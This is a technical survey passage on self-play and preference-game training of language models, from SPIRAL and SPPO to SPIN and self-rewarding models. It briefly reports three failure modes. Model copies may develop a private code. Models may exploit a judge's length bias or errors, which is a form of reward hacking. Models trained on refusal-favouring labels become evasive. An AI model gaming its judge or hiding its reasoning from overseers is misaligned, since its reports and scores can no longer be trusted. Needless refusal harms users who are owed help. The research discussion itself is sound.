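A Go program chooses among at most 362 moves, while a language model's move can be thousands of tokens long, including the reasoning it writes before acting. The whole game may produce only one reward. As in AlphaGo's self-play training, a win also reinforces the winner's mistakes, which for a language model include faulty reasoning.

Language models can't realistically begin self-play from random weights, as AlphaZero did, because random strings of tokens would almost never contain a legal move. They start instead as pretrained models, which learned to write fluently from human text. Further training can damage that fluency, since the result of a game may not depend on whether the text is readable. Two copies could develop a private code, as the Hanabi agents did, or stop explaining their moves. To limit this, designers often add a penalty for moving away from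 the original model, like the one that kept Diplodocus close to human play, or mix ordinary questions and answers into the training data.

### Adversarial Taboo

*Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019) introduced a word game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and, without using it, tries to get a defender to say it unknowingly. The defender wins by announcing a correct guess, but a wrong guess loses. A program can decide the winner by searching the text for the word.

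In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the game to train two models. The models could not reliably follow the rules, so they first imitated games played by GPT-4. They then played three rounds against themselves with words from a list of 50,000, learning only from the winner's side of each game. The method, called SPAG, also used a penalty for drifting and ordinary instruction data.

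LLaMA-2-7B's average score on eight tests, mostly of reasoning, rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and to 52.6 after self-play. Much of this improvement did not require self-play. When Cheng and colleagues followed imitation with training on instruction data alone, the average reached 51.2, compared with 51.7 after the first round of self-play. Later rounds added 0.9 points. The second model, Baichuan-2-13B, improved from 54.2 to 56.8, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell slightly.

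### SPIRAL

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the imitation stage and let models learn during play instead of between large rounds. The models played noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. One network played both sides, with a prompt stating which player it was, and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The reward came only at the end of the game and was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

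The two roles are not equally easy. In noughts and crosses, for example, the first player has an advantage, and a model shouldn't get credit just for moving first. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate baseline b for each role in each game, which is a running average of the result R:

b ← 0.95 × b + 0.05 × R

advantage = R − b

If the baseline is 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. A draw counts as −0.4 for the first player, who did worse than usual, and 0.4 for the second.

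Training failed without these baselines. The model's responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to bare answers such as "bet", and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse" and attribute it to the noisier updates. With the baselines, responses stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters, even though SPIRAL used no penalty for drifting from the original model.

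Liu and colleagues tested five models on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of science and general questions, none of which they had used in training. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
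| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

They also replaced the copy with fixed opponents. Training against random moves made performance collapse. Training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped at first, but reasoning scores levelled off as the model learned to beat it, eventually winning 62.5% of games. In self-play, the model kept winning about half its games against a slightly older version, and its scores rose further. Pollack and Blair had seen the same benefit from a matched opponent in backgammon.

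### MARSHAL

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added cooperation to self-play. Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason, played noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a reduced version of Hanabi in which both players receive a point for each card they play successfully.

Players earn rewards throughout a game of Hanabi, so MARSHAL credits each turn only with the rewards from that turn onwards. If a player's three turns bring 1, 0 and 1 points, the turns are credited with 2, 1 and 1. Training then subtracts the average total for that player's role. If the average is 1.5, the first turn receives +0.5 and the other two receive −0.5. A model trained on the same games with SPIRAL's method scored less than half as much as MARSHAL's model at the reduced Hanabi.

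Yuan and colleagues tested the model alone and in two systems that combine several copies of it. In one system the copies argue for different answers, and in the other they work together. The table shows averages over seven sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Trained with SPIRAL | Trained with MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Arguing copies | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
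| Cooperating copies | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

MARSHAL's advantage over SPIRAL appears only when copies of the model work with or against one another. Training on Hanabi seems to have helped with cooperation, since cooperating copies trained without it scored 80.3. The largest gain by either system on any one test was 10 points, on a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, which amounts to three more correct answers.

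### Do games teach general reasoning?

SPIRAL's large gains, from 8 to 10.5 points, are all in base models, which have learned to predict text but not to answer questions. The two models with further training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. This pattern fits better with games largely bringing out abilities a base model already has than with games teaching reasoning that ordinary training doesn't. If games taught such reasoning, the two models with further training should have gained more.

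The choice of game also mattered less than one might expect. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together. Kuhn poker has only three cards and little to learn, but it gives a model practice at working through a problem before answering.

Some of the improvement probably comes from following instructions better. Liu and colleagues tested their models against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Pig Dice, a game of chance that none had trained on. The base model won 0.2% of games. After training only on noughts and crosses, it won 97.6%, the same as an instruction-trained model that hadn't practised any games. Noughts and crosses can't have taught it much about dice, so the base model had probably often failed to give a valid move. The base model also did worse than random play at noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker.

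Answer format is unlikely to explain all the gains on the reasoning tests. On the science and general questions, the Qwen base models received worked examples that showed them how to answer. The game-trained models received none, yet the smaller one scored 9.5 and 11.3 points higher than its base model. However, training may be better than a few examples at making a model work carefully every time.

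The controls don't settle whether training brought out abilities the models already had. Liu and colleagues argue that the collapse against random opponents rules out the idea that almost any reward would have brought out the same abilities. But a random opponent also changes which moves win, and may reward careless ones. Imitation produced a gain more than half as large as SPIRAL's in both Qwen base models, but it also taught them a stronger model's reasoning. A better control would reward the same base model only for well-formed answers.

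Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to look for the same habits of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the self-play model analysed separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, but calculated expected values in 78% of games and only 28% of solutions. A habit can therefore appear in both settings, but this doesn't show that the games caused the improvement in mathematics. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that rewarding only the final result can teach rules such as "King beats Queen", which are useless elsewhere. Its method gives more weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks general and adapts to the play.

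MARSHAL's results for the model on its own are weaker evidence. About 85% of the net gain comes from AQuA, a test of algebra word problems, where the score rose from 39.8 to 52.0. The untrained model scored 80.7 on the same test when its copies argued with one another, though different software scored the answers. The size of that gap suggests that the 39.8 partly reflects how the software read the answers. The score on graduate-level science questions fell from 39.4 to 34.9. MARSHAL penalized invalid moves heavily, and trained copies made fewer formatting errors when they argued. But failures such as ignoring the other copy fell by more, so the training probably did improve how the copies worked together.

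In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) compared training on games with ordinary reasoning training. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games and other tasks, and separate copies on mathematics and on code. The game-trained model did best on Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning problems, with 63.5% correct. This strengthens the case that games can teach skills useful elsewhere, at least on one benchmark. The model learned by playing alone, so transfer from games does not require self-play.

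## Preference training as a two-player game (2023 to 2026)

Since 2023, researchers have applied self-play to requests such as writing a condolence letter, which, unlike noughts and crosses, have no rules for deciding a winner. Two copies of a language model answer the same prompt, and a judge chooses between the answers. The aim is a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. Ordinary preference training instead looks for the answers with the highest score. The two aims can lead to different policies when preferences run in a circle, so that A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

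### The standard method

Most preference models give each answer y a single score r(y), and developers usually call them reward models. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. This is the Elo formula on another scale, where a lead of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

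Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy π to maximize

average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting model, KL measures how far the policy has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the scores are less reliable for answers unlike those the labellers compared. The best policy for this objective has the same form as the one Diplodocus used in Diplomacy:

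π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Solving the last formula for the score gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that depends only on the probabilities the language model itself assigns:

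loss = −log σ(β × log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β × log(π(l) / π_ref(l)))

Here w is the preferred answer, l is the other, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). At the start of training both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of w and halving that of l lowers the loss to 0.626.

### What one score per answer cannot express

Suppose labellers prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. The table gives each answer's chance of winning. An answer compared with itself counts as a tie.

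| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the answers by their total wins, so A comes first. The fitted scores are about 0.28 for A, 0.14 for C and −0.41 for B. With these scores, the model predicts that A beats C 53% of the time, but C wins 70% of those comparisons. No set of scores can match all three majority preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

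The error carries over into the policy. If the starting model gives the three answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the best policy under the standard objective answers A about 80% of the time, C about 20% and B almost never. A policy that always answered C would beat it 66% of the time.

To find a mixture that no rival can beat, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three answers. Compared with an even chance, A gains 0.4 against B and loses 0.2 against C. It breaks even against the mixture if 0.4b = 0.2c, so c must be twice b. B loses 0.4 against A and gains 0.1 against C, so it breaks even if 0.4a = 0.1c, and c must be four times a. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the mixture is 1/7 A, 2/7 B and 4/7 C. Each answer then wins exactly half its comparisons against it:

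A: (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3) / 7 = 3.5 / 7 = 0.5

B: (1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.6) / 7 = 3.5 / 7 = 0.5

C: (1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.5) / 7 = 3.5 / 7 = 0.5

Any other policy is a mixture of A, B and C, so it also wins exactly half. The answer that Bradley-Terry ranked first has the smallest share.

Preferences that form a cycle are called intransitive. The psychologist Amos Tversky found them in individuals in 1969, and groups can have them even when every member is consistent. If a third of labellers rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The cycle in the table is too strong to arise this way. A labeller with a fixed ranking can agree with at most two of its three majorities, so if every labeller were consistent, the three percentages would add up to at most 200%. They add up to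 220%, so some of these imaginary labellers must have inconsistent preferences.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three possible answers and three kinds of people in nearly equal numbers. The first answer scores highest when one kind makes up slightly less than a third of the population, and the second when it makes up slightly more. A policy that only maximizes the score therefore switches completely from the first answer to the second after a small change in the population, while the equilibrium mixture of answers barely changes.

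Scores also depend on how often labellers compared each pair of answers. In the table above, if they compared A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, Bradley-Terry would rank C first. A preference model that takes both answers as input and predicts the winner avoids this problem in principle, though with limited data it will still be less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on.

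### The minimax winner

The mixture of sevenths is a minimax winner, a concept from social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of many people. It is the policy with the best result against its most damaging rival:

π\* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π beats π′)

The two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, so subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum. Both sides choose from the same answers, so neither has an advantage, and the value of the game is a 50% chance of winning for each. A minimax winner therefore wins at least half the time against any opponent.

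In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out that a minimax winner always exists, and that it matches the highest-scoring policy whenever a single set of scores explains the preferences. They also prove that standard RLHF and DPO can miss the minimax winner when no such scores exist. A language model is well suited to playing a mixture because it already samples its answers at random.

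Finding an equilibrium normally takes two learners, which requires a lot of memory and computation when each is a large neural network. Swamy and colleagues showed that one learner is enough in the preference game. If two copies start with the same policy and use the same learning rule, each answer has the same win rate for both, because the game is symmetric. Both copies therefore make the same update and stay identical in every round, so only one needs to be stored.

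The guarantee from regret minimization in poker then applies, so the average of the learner's policies approaches a minimax winner, though the latest policy may not.

### SPO and SPPO

Swamy and colleagues call their method self-play preference optimization (SPO). The model produces several answers, a judge compares them, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. An answer's reward changes as the model trains, because the answers it is compared with improve.

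The update follows from the standard objective. Let π_t be the current model and P(y beats π_t) the win rate of answer y against it. Use this win rate as the score and π_t as the reference, and write the penalty as 1/η:

average of P(y beats π_t) − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_t)

The best policy has the same form as before:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) × exp(η × P(y beats π_t)) / Z

Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A language model can write far too many answers for anyone to compute it. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, dealt with this by taking logarithms:

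log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η × P(y beats π_t) − log Z

They then replaced log Z with η/2, its value when every comparison is equally likely to go either way. Training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides:

loss = (log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η × (P(y beats π_t) − 1/2))²

Their method, SPPO, thus makes an answer more probable if it wins more than half its comparisons and less probable if it wins fewer. SPPO gives each answer its own target, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so it can fall simply because the losing answer becomes less probable.

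If the three answers in the example start out equally likely, A wins 57% of its comparisons, C 53% and B 40%. With η at 1, one exact update changes the probabilities to 35.5% for A, 34.4% for C and 30.1% for B, which moves A further from its equilibrium share of 14%. As B becomes rarer, A gets fewer chances to beat B, and C gains on A. Wu and colleagues proved that, with suitably small updates, the average policy's gap from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

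Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on control tasks instead of language models. In a small problem with three options and intransitive preferences, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while training with a reward model settled on a single option. Another test used a simulated four-legged ant walking around a plane, with circular preferences in which each finishing position lost to those in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. The ant's finishing positions kept circling during training, so only their average matched the expected solution. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, SPO did noticeably worse than the reward model on some tasks. The standard method has the advantage that fitting scores to many labels averages out mistakes.

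Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct using about 60,000 prompts and PairRM, a small existing preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judging model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After adjusting for the judging model's bias toward long answers, the win rate was 28.5% for Mistral and 38.8% for Llama, both more than 11 points higher than before training.

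### Nash learning from human feedback

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and co-workers with the first study of preference learning as a search for equilibrium. Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted the latest policy itself to converge, as in the regularized methods used for Stratego, so they added a penalty of strength τ for each player's distance from the starting model. The penalized game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as the common target of several later algorithms.

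Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains against a blend m_t of the current and starting models:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) × exp(η × P(y beats m_t))

With suitable step sizes, the latest policy's distance from the equilibrium after T rounds, measured by KL, is at most

8 / (τ² × (T + 1))

With τ at 0.1, this limit takes about 8,000 rounds to fall to 0.1, although actual convergence may be faster. The proof assumes that training can set the probability of each answer separately, which is not true of a neural network.

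In an experiment on summarizing text, Munos and colleagues varied how much of the starting model was mixed into the opponent. They used another language model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the resulting summaries with those of a model trained by standard RLHF.

| Opponent during training | Wins against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| Current model | 48.9% |
| Blend with 1/8 weight on the starting model | 59.8% |
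| Blend with 3/4 weight on the starting model | 28.4% |
| Starting model | 14.8% |

Training against a fixed opponent did worst, as Pollack and Blair had found in backgammon. The comparison with RLHF is less informative, because the two methods learned from different preference models and the researchers did not tune the settings thoroughly. Intermediate weights on the starting model also gave uneven results, with 51.9% at a weight of 1/4 and 56.1% at 3/8.

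### Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) turns the same self-play update into a series of large training rounds. In each round, the model learns to make the differences between its log-probabilities for answers match the differences between those answers' win rates. The average policy again approaches the minimax winner.

Rosset and colleagues also proved that each exact update beats the previous policy. The penalized objective is 1/2 for a policy that doesn't change, since it ties with itself and pays no penalty. The best policy must do at least as well, so

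P(π_{t+1} beats π_t) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) × KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)

This does not guarantee progress towards equilibrium, as the cycle in rock-paper-scissors shows.

The practical version of DNO is simpler than the theory and relies heavily on a stronger model. In each round, the student model writes several answers to a prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo adds one of its own and rates them all. DNO keeps pairs with clearly different ratings and trains the student on them with the DPO loss, using the student from the start of the round as the reference. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7% to 33%. Some of that gain came from learning to write like GPT-4 Turbo, which is not self-play.

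### The 2026 re-implementation

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt DNO from its published description. They knew of no earlier independent re-implementation. The teacher in their main runs was GPT-4o, which rated five of the student's answers and one of its own for each prompt on a scale from 0 to 6. To count as preferred, an answer needed a score of at least 5 and usually a lead of at least two points.

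After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3%, higher than the 41.4% of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model nearly nine times as large. The win rate of Mistral 7B Instruct rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

Tsai and colleagues then repeated the Llama training with parts of the method removed or changed. The full method scored 43.9% in this set of runs.

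| Change | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| Leave out the teacher's answers | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Always prefer the teacher's answer | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Use only pairs that the teacher's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| Do not reuse pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% |

The last run started from a different model, and the matching run that reused earlier pairs scored 44.9%. The changes therefore lowered the length-adjusted win rate by about 6 to 10 points. Most of them barely changed the unadjusted win rate, so the apparent benefit of the full method depends on the length adjustment. Tsai and colleagues had not checked that the adjustment works for answers this long.

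The run without the teacher's answers is the closest to self-play with an outside judge. It scored 37.0%, which is 5.3 points above the original Llama model and almost the same as ordinary DPO on an existing set of answers. The comparison with DPO is not controlled, because the two runs used different data and amounts of training, but it gives little reason to credit self-play with most of DNO's gain.

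Tsai and colleagues ran all their experiments in 2024, with only one run per setting, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between runs. GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge on the final test and one of the opponents. The researchers cite a study by Li and colleagues in which judges strongly favoured students trained on the judges' own data. Replacing GPT-4o as the rater with a larger model from the student's own family kept 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral. But GPT-4o was still the judge, and the researchers hadn't recorded which model wrote the teacher's answers.

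Answer length is another reason for caution. Llama's answers grew from an average of 2,237 characters to 3,786, and Mistral's from 1,375 to 7,506. Longer answers can contain more useful information, but answers would also grow if a model had learned to exploit its judge's bias toward length.

The experiments also did not test the theory's main claimed advantage. Tsai and colleagues did not measure how their models handled intransitive preferences or evaluate the average policy that the guarantee covers. The guarantees describe what happens over many rounds, but their models trained for three, and Rosset and colleagues' largest run had six. The practical method also treats the preferred answer as certain to win, while the theory puts its target probability at 73% at most, unless the designers rescale the win rates.

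### Repairs to the basic methods

Later variants address weaknesses in SPPO. After several rounds, the policy can move so far from its starting model that the preference model is no longer reliable on its answers. *RSPO* (2025) restores a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) changes the update to make the latest policy converge, so developers don't need an average over rounds.

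SPPO can also deteriorate when its judge is too confident. In *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), PairRM often declared a near-certain winner between two answers that meant the same thing, and SPPO then trained the model on the supposed difference. Their correction shrinks the win rate towards one half as the answers become more similar:

corrected win rate = 1/2 + (1 − similarity) × (win rate − 1/2)

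If two answers have a similarity of 0.9, a win rate of 95% becomes 54.5%. A second change keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart. With this method, Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.5%.

### Which prompts help

A model that learns by comparing its own answers may learn little from a prompt if all the answers are poor. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, measured each prompt's difficulty by having a model answer it ten times and averaging the scores a separate reward model gave the answers. They trained models with DPO on either the hardest quarter of the prompts or an equal number of easier ones. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

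| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts still helped, but less than easier ones for all but the strongest of the three models. Training on only the easiest 30% of prompts instead of the full set raised the Tulu model's score from 34.4% to 38.9% and Mistral's from 29.2% to 31.4%. Xiao and colleagues tried several subset sizes on the same benchmark, which may exaggerate the improvement, but both models also did slightly better on a second test.

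Using the best of 20 attempts at the hard prompts, or a preferred answer from a 70-billion-parameter model, brought no clear improvement, so poor answers do not seem to be the whole explanation. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the capacity to learn from these prompts. The right prompt difficulty therefore depends on the model being trained, as the right opponent in a board game depends on the player.

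### Where the preferences come from

In all these methods, the preference judgements come from outside the policy. Developers therefore still need preference labels, although self-play changes how they use them.

| Method | Source of preferences in the experiments | Policy that the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | Trained pairwise preference model | Latest |
| SPO | Rules programmed by the researchers | Average |
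| SPPO | PairRM | Average |
| DNO | GPT-4 Turbo | Average |

Once developers have a judge, it can keep comparing the model's new answers without further hand labeling. Wu and colleagues needed only prompts and PairRM for this stage. But a judge trained on older answers may become less reliable as the model changes, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner correctly even when the play is unfamiliar.

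Finding the exact minimax winner would not solve this problem, because the judge's preferences define the game. If PairRM mistakenly prefers one of two equivalent answers, a policy that ignores the mistake could lose to one that exploits it.

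## Training language models without human preference labels (2022 to 2026)

SPPO and the other preference games need an outside judge, and DNO also relied on a stronger model's answers. Several research groups have tried to train assistants without collecting human preference labels. Some use a language model to compare the answers. Others skip the comparison by treating a demonstration as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. These methods require much less labelling, but people still decide at some stage what counts as a good answer.

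### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmlessness. They started from a model they had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would answer harmful requests, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then asked it to criticize each answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. The model did this four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

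In the next stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each prompt, and a judging model chose between them using a principle picked at random. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The judge's probability for each answer became the label, so a 70% preference was recorded as 0.7 rather than 1. A preference model was trained on 182,831 of these AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as in RLHF.

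Crowdworkers found models trained with AI labels more harmless, at the same level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But Anthropic had collected the human labels earlier, when it simply asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, and they often chose a refusal. For the final comparison, it told workers to prefer answers that engaged with the request over evasive ones if both were equally harmless. The models trained on human labels had therefore learned behaviour that the final comparison penalized. The result shows that a list of principles is easier to change than a large set of labels, but it does not show that the model judged harm more accurately than people did.

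Training for too long made the assistant overly harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The experiments date from 2022 and used models with up to 52 billion parameters, so they do not show how developers divide judging between humans and models today.

### SPIN

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which needs demonstrations but no judge. Each round has three steps:

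1. The current model, p_t, writes an answer y′ to each prompt that comes with a demonstration y.
2. Training produces a new model, p, that can tell the demonstrations from p_t's answers.
3. The new model replaces p_t and writes the answers for the next round.

The new model tells answers apart by how much more probable it makes them than p_t did. Training minimizes

loss = log(1 + exp(−(λ log(p(y) / p_t(y)) − λ log(p(y′) / p_t(y′)))))

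This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred answer, the model's own answer as the rejected one, and λ in place of β.

Once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, nothing distinguishes them. No change to the model can then lower the average loss, which stays at log 2, or 0.693. Chen and colleagues proved that training can stop at this point and that, with a suitable λ, it cannot stop anywhere else. The proof assumes that the network can reproduce the distribution of the demonstrations, p_data, exactly. If each round of training is also exact, the update is

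p_{t+1}(y) ∝ p_t(y) × (p_data(y) / p_t(y))^(1/λ)

Suppose 80% of the demonstrations for a prompt are direct and 20% are vague, while the model gives direct answers only 20% of the time. With λ at 2, the model's share of direct answers rises to 50%, 67% and 74% over three rounds, then approaches 80% and goes no higher, even if direct answers are always better. With λ below 1/2, the formula overshoots the target by more each round, so the theorem shows where training can stop but doesn't guarantee that training will reach that point.

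Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model. The demonstrations in their experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so the ceiling was the quality of those models' answers. The paper nonetheless describes the demonstrations as human.

They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 of these prompts. Its average score on six tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. After two rounds, it scored higher than a version of Zephyr trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

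Zephyr had already trained on all 200,000 dialogues in the collection, and further ordinary fine-tuning on them added less than one point. Comparing the demonstrations with the model's own answers therefore taught it something that imitating them had not. In one example, the original model invented percentages when asked how people in Southampton commute. After one round, it said it had no current figures and described the options in general terms, much as the demonstration did.

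### Repairs to SPIN in 2026

SPIN can become unstable as the model catches up with its demonstrations. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, point out that when the demonstrated answer and the model's own answer are identical, every model has the same loss, so there is no gradient to train on. They also found that SPIN's score doesn't reliably predict what the model will write, because it measures the change in an answer's probability rather than the probability itself. In nearly half the samples they examined, a higher score went with a lower probability.

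Their method, T-SPIN, adds a third answer, y₀, written by the original model before any self-play. With ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), the loss is

loss = ℓ(α log p(y) − α log p(y′)) + β × ℓ(α log p(y′) − α log p(y₀))

The new term rewards the model for assigning higher probability to its recent answers than to its original ones, which still provides a training signal when y and y′ match. The loss also uses the model's probabilities directly instead of their ratios to those of p_t.

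Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, address another weakness. SPIN can widen the gap between demonstrations and the model's own answers by making both less probable, provided its own answers fall faster. This happened in their SPIN runs. IRIS scores the two kinds of answer separately. With r = log(p / p_t), its loss is

−1/(α − 1) × log E[exp((α − 1) × r(y))] + 1/α × log E[exp(α × r(y′))]

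where E is an average over demonstrations in the first term and over the model's answers in the second. A larger α concentrates training on the answers with the highest r. IRIS uses a large α while the gap is wide and lowers it as the gap closes.

Liao and colleagues compared the methods on Zephyr, using 50,000 demonstrations for each kind of self-play. The table gives average scores on ten tests.

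| Training | After one round | Best of five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.08 | 41.17 (third) |
| T-SPIN | 39.90 | 43.56 (fifth) |
| IRIS | 40.90 | 44.57 (fifth) |

Zephyr scored 38.35 before self-play, and ordinary fine-tuning on 200,000 demonstrations raised its score to 41.99. About 70% of IRIS's gain over the original model comes from one instruction-following test and one school mathematics test. IRIS's advantage over T-SPIN depends on adjusting α during training, since the best run with a fixed α reached only 43.14.

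Liao and colleagues report that IRIS needs only 26,000 demonstrations to beat ordinary fine-tuning on 200,000, and Wang and colleagues make a similar claim for T-SPIN with 50,000. These comparisons exaggerate the reduction in data because they start from Zephyr, which had already been trained on the full set.

IRIS and T-SPIN are still limited by the demonstrations, as SPIN is. Liao and colleagues prove that the fixed point of IRIS, like that of SPIN, is a model whose answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. T-SPIN's extra term compares the model only with earlier versions of itself, so the demonstrations remain the only evidence of what a good answer looks like.

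### Models that score their own answers

A model that can recognise its better answers might pass such a ceiling. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both write and score answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written demonstrations and 1,630 examples of judging. The model had drafted the judging examples, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

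A separate, fixed model wrote the prompts. In each round, the model being trained wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times, awarding up to five points for qualities such as relevance, completeness and clarity. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The updated model then wrote and scored the next set of answers.

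| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the human examples | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

GPT-4 judged the answers, and the win rates are not adjusted for length, so longer answers may account for part of the gain. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and ranked the models in the same order. The final column shows how often the model ranked two answers as people had. This figure was 65.1% without the judging examples. Adding those human-filtered examples raised it by 13.6 points, and self-training raised it by another 3.

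*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a way to keep training the judge. The model scores each answer 11 times, and the researchers pick the answer whose scores vary most. The model then compares pairs of its own judgements on that answer for how well they follow the scoring criteria. It compares each pair in both orders, because model judges tend to favour whichever option comes first. The researchers then use DPO to train the model on the best and worst judgements, as well as on the usual pairs of answers.

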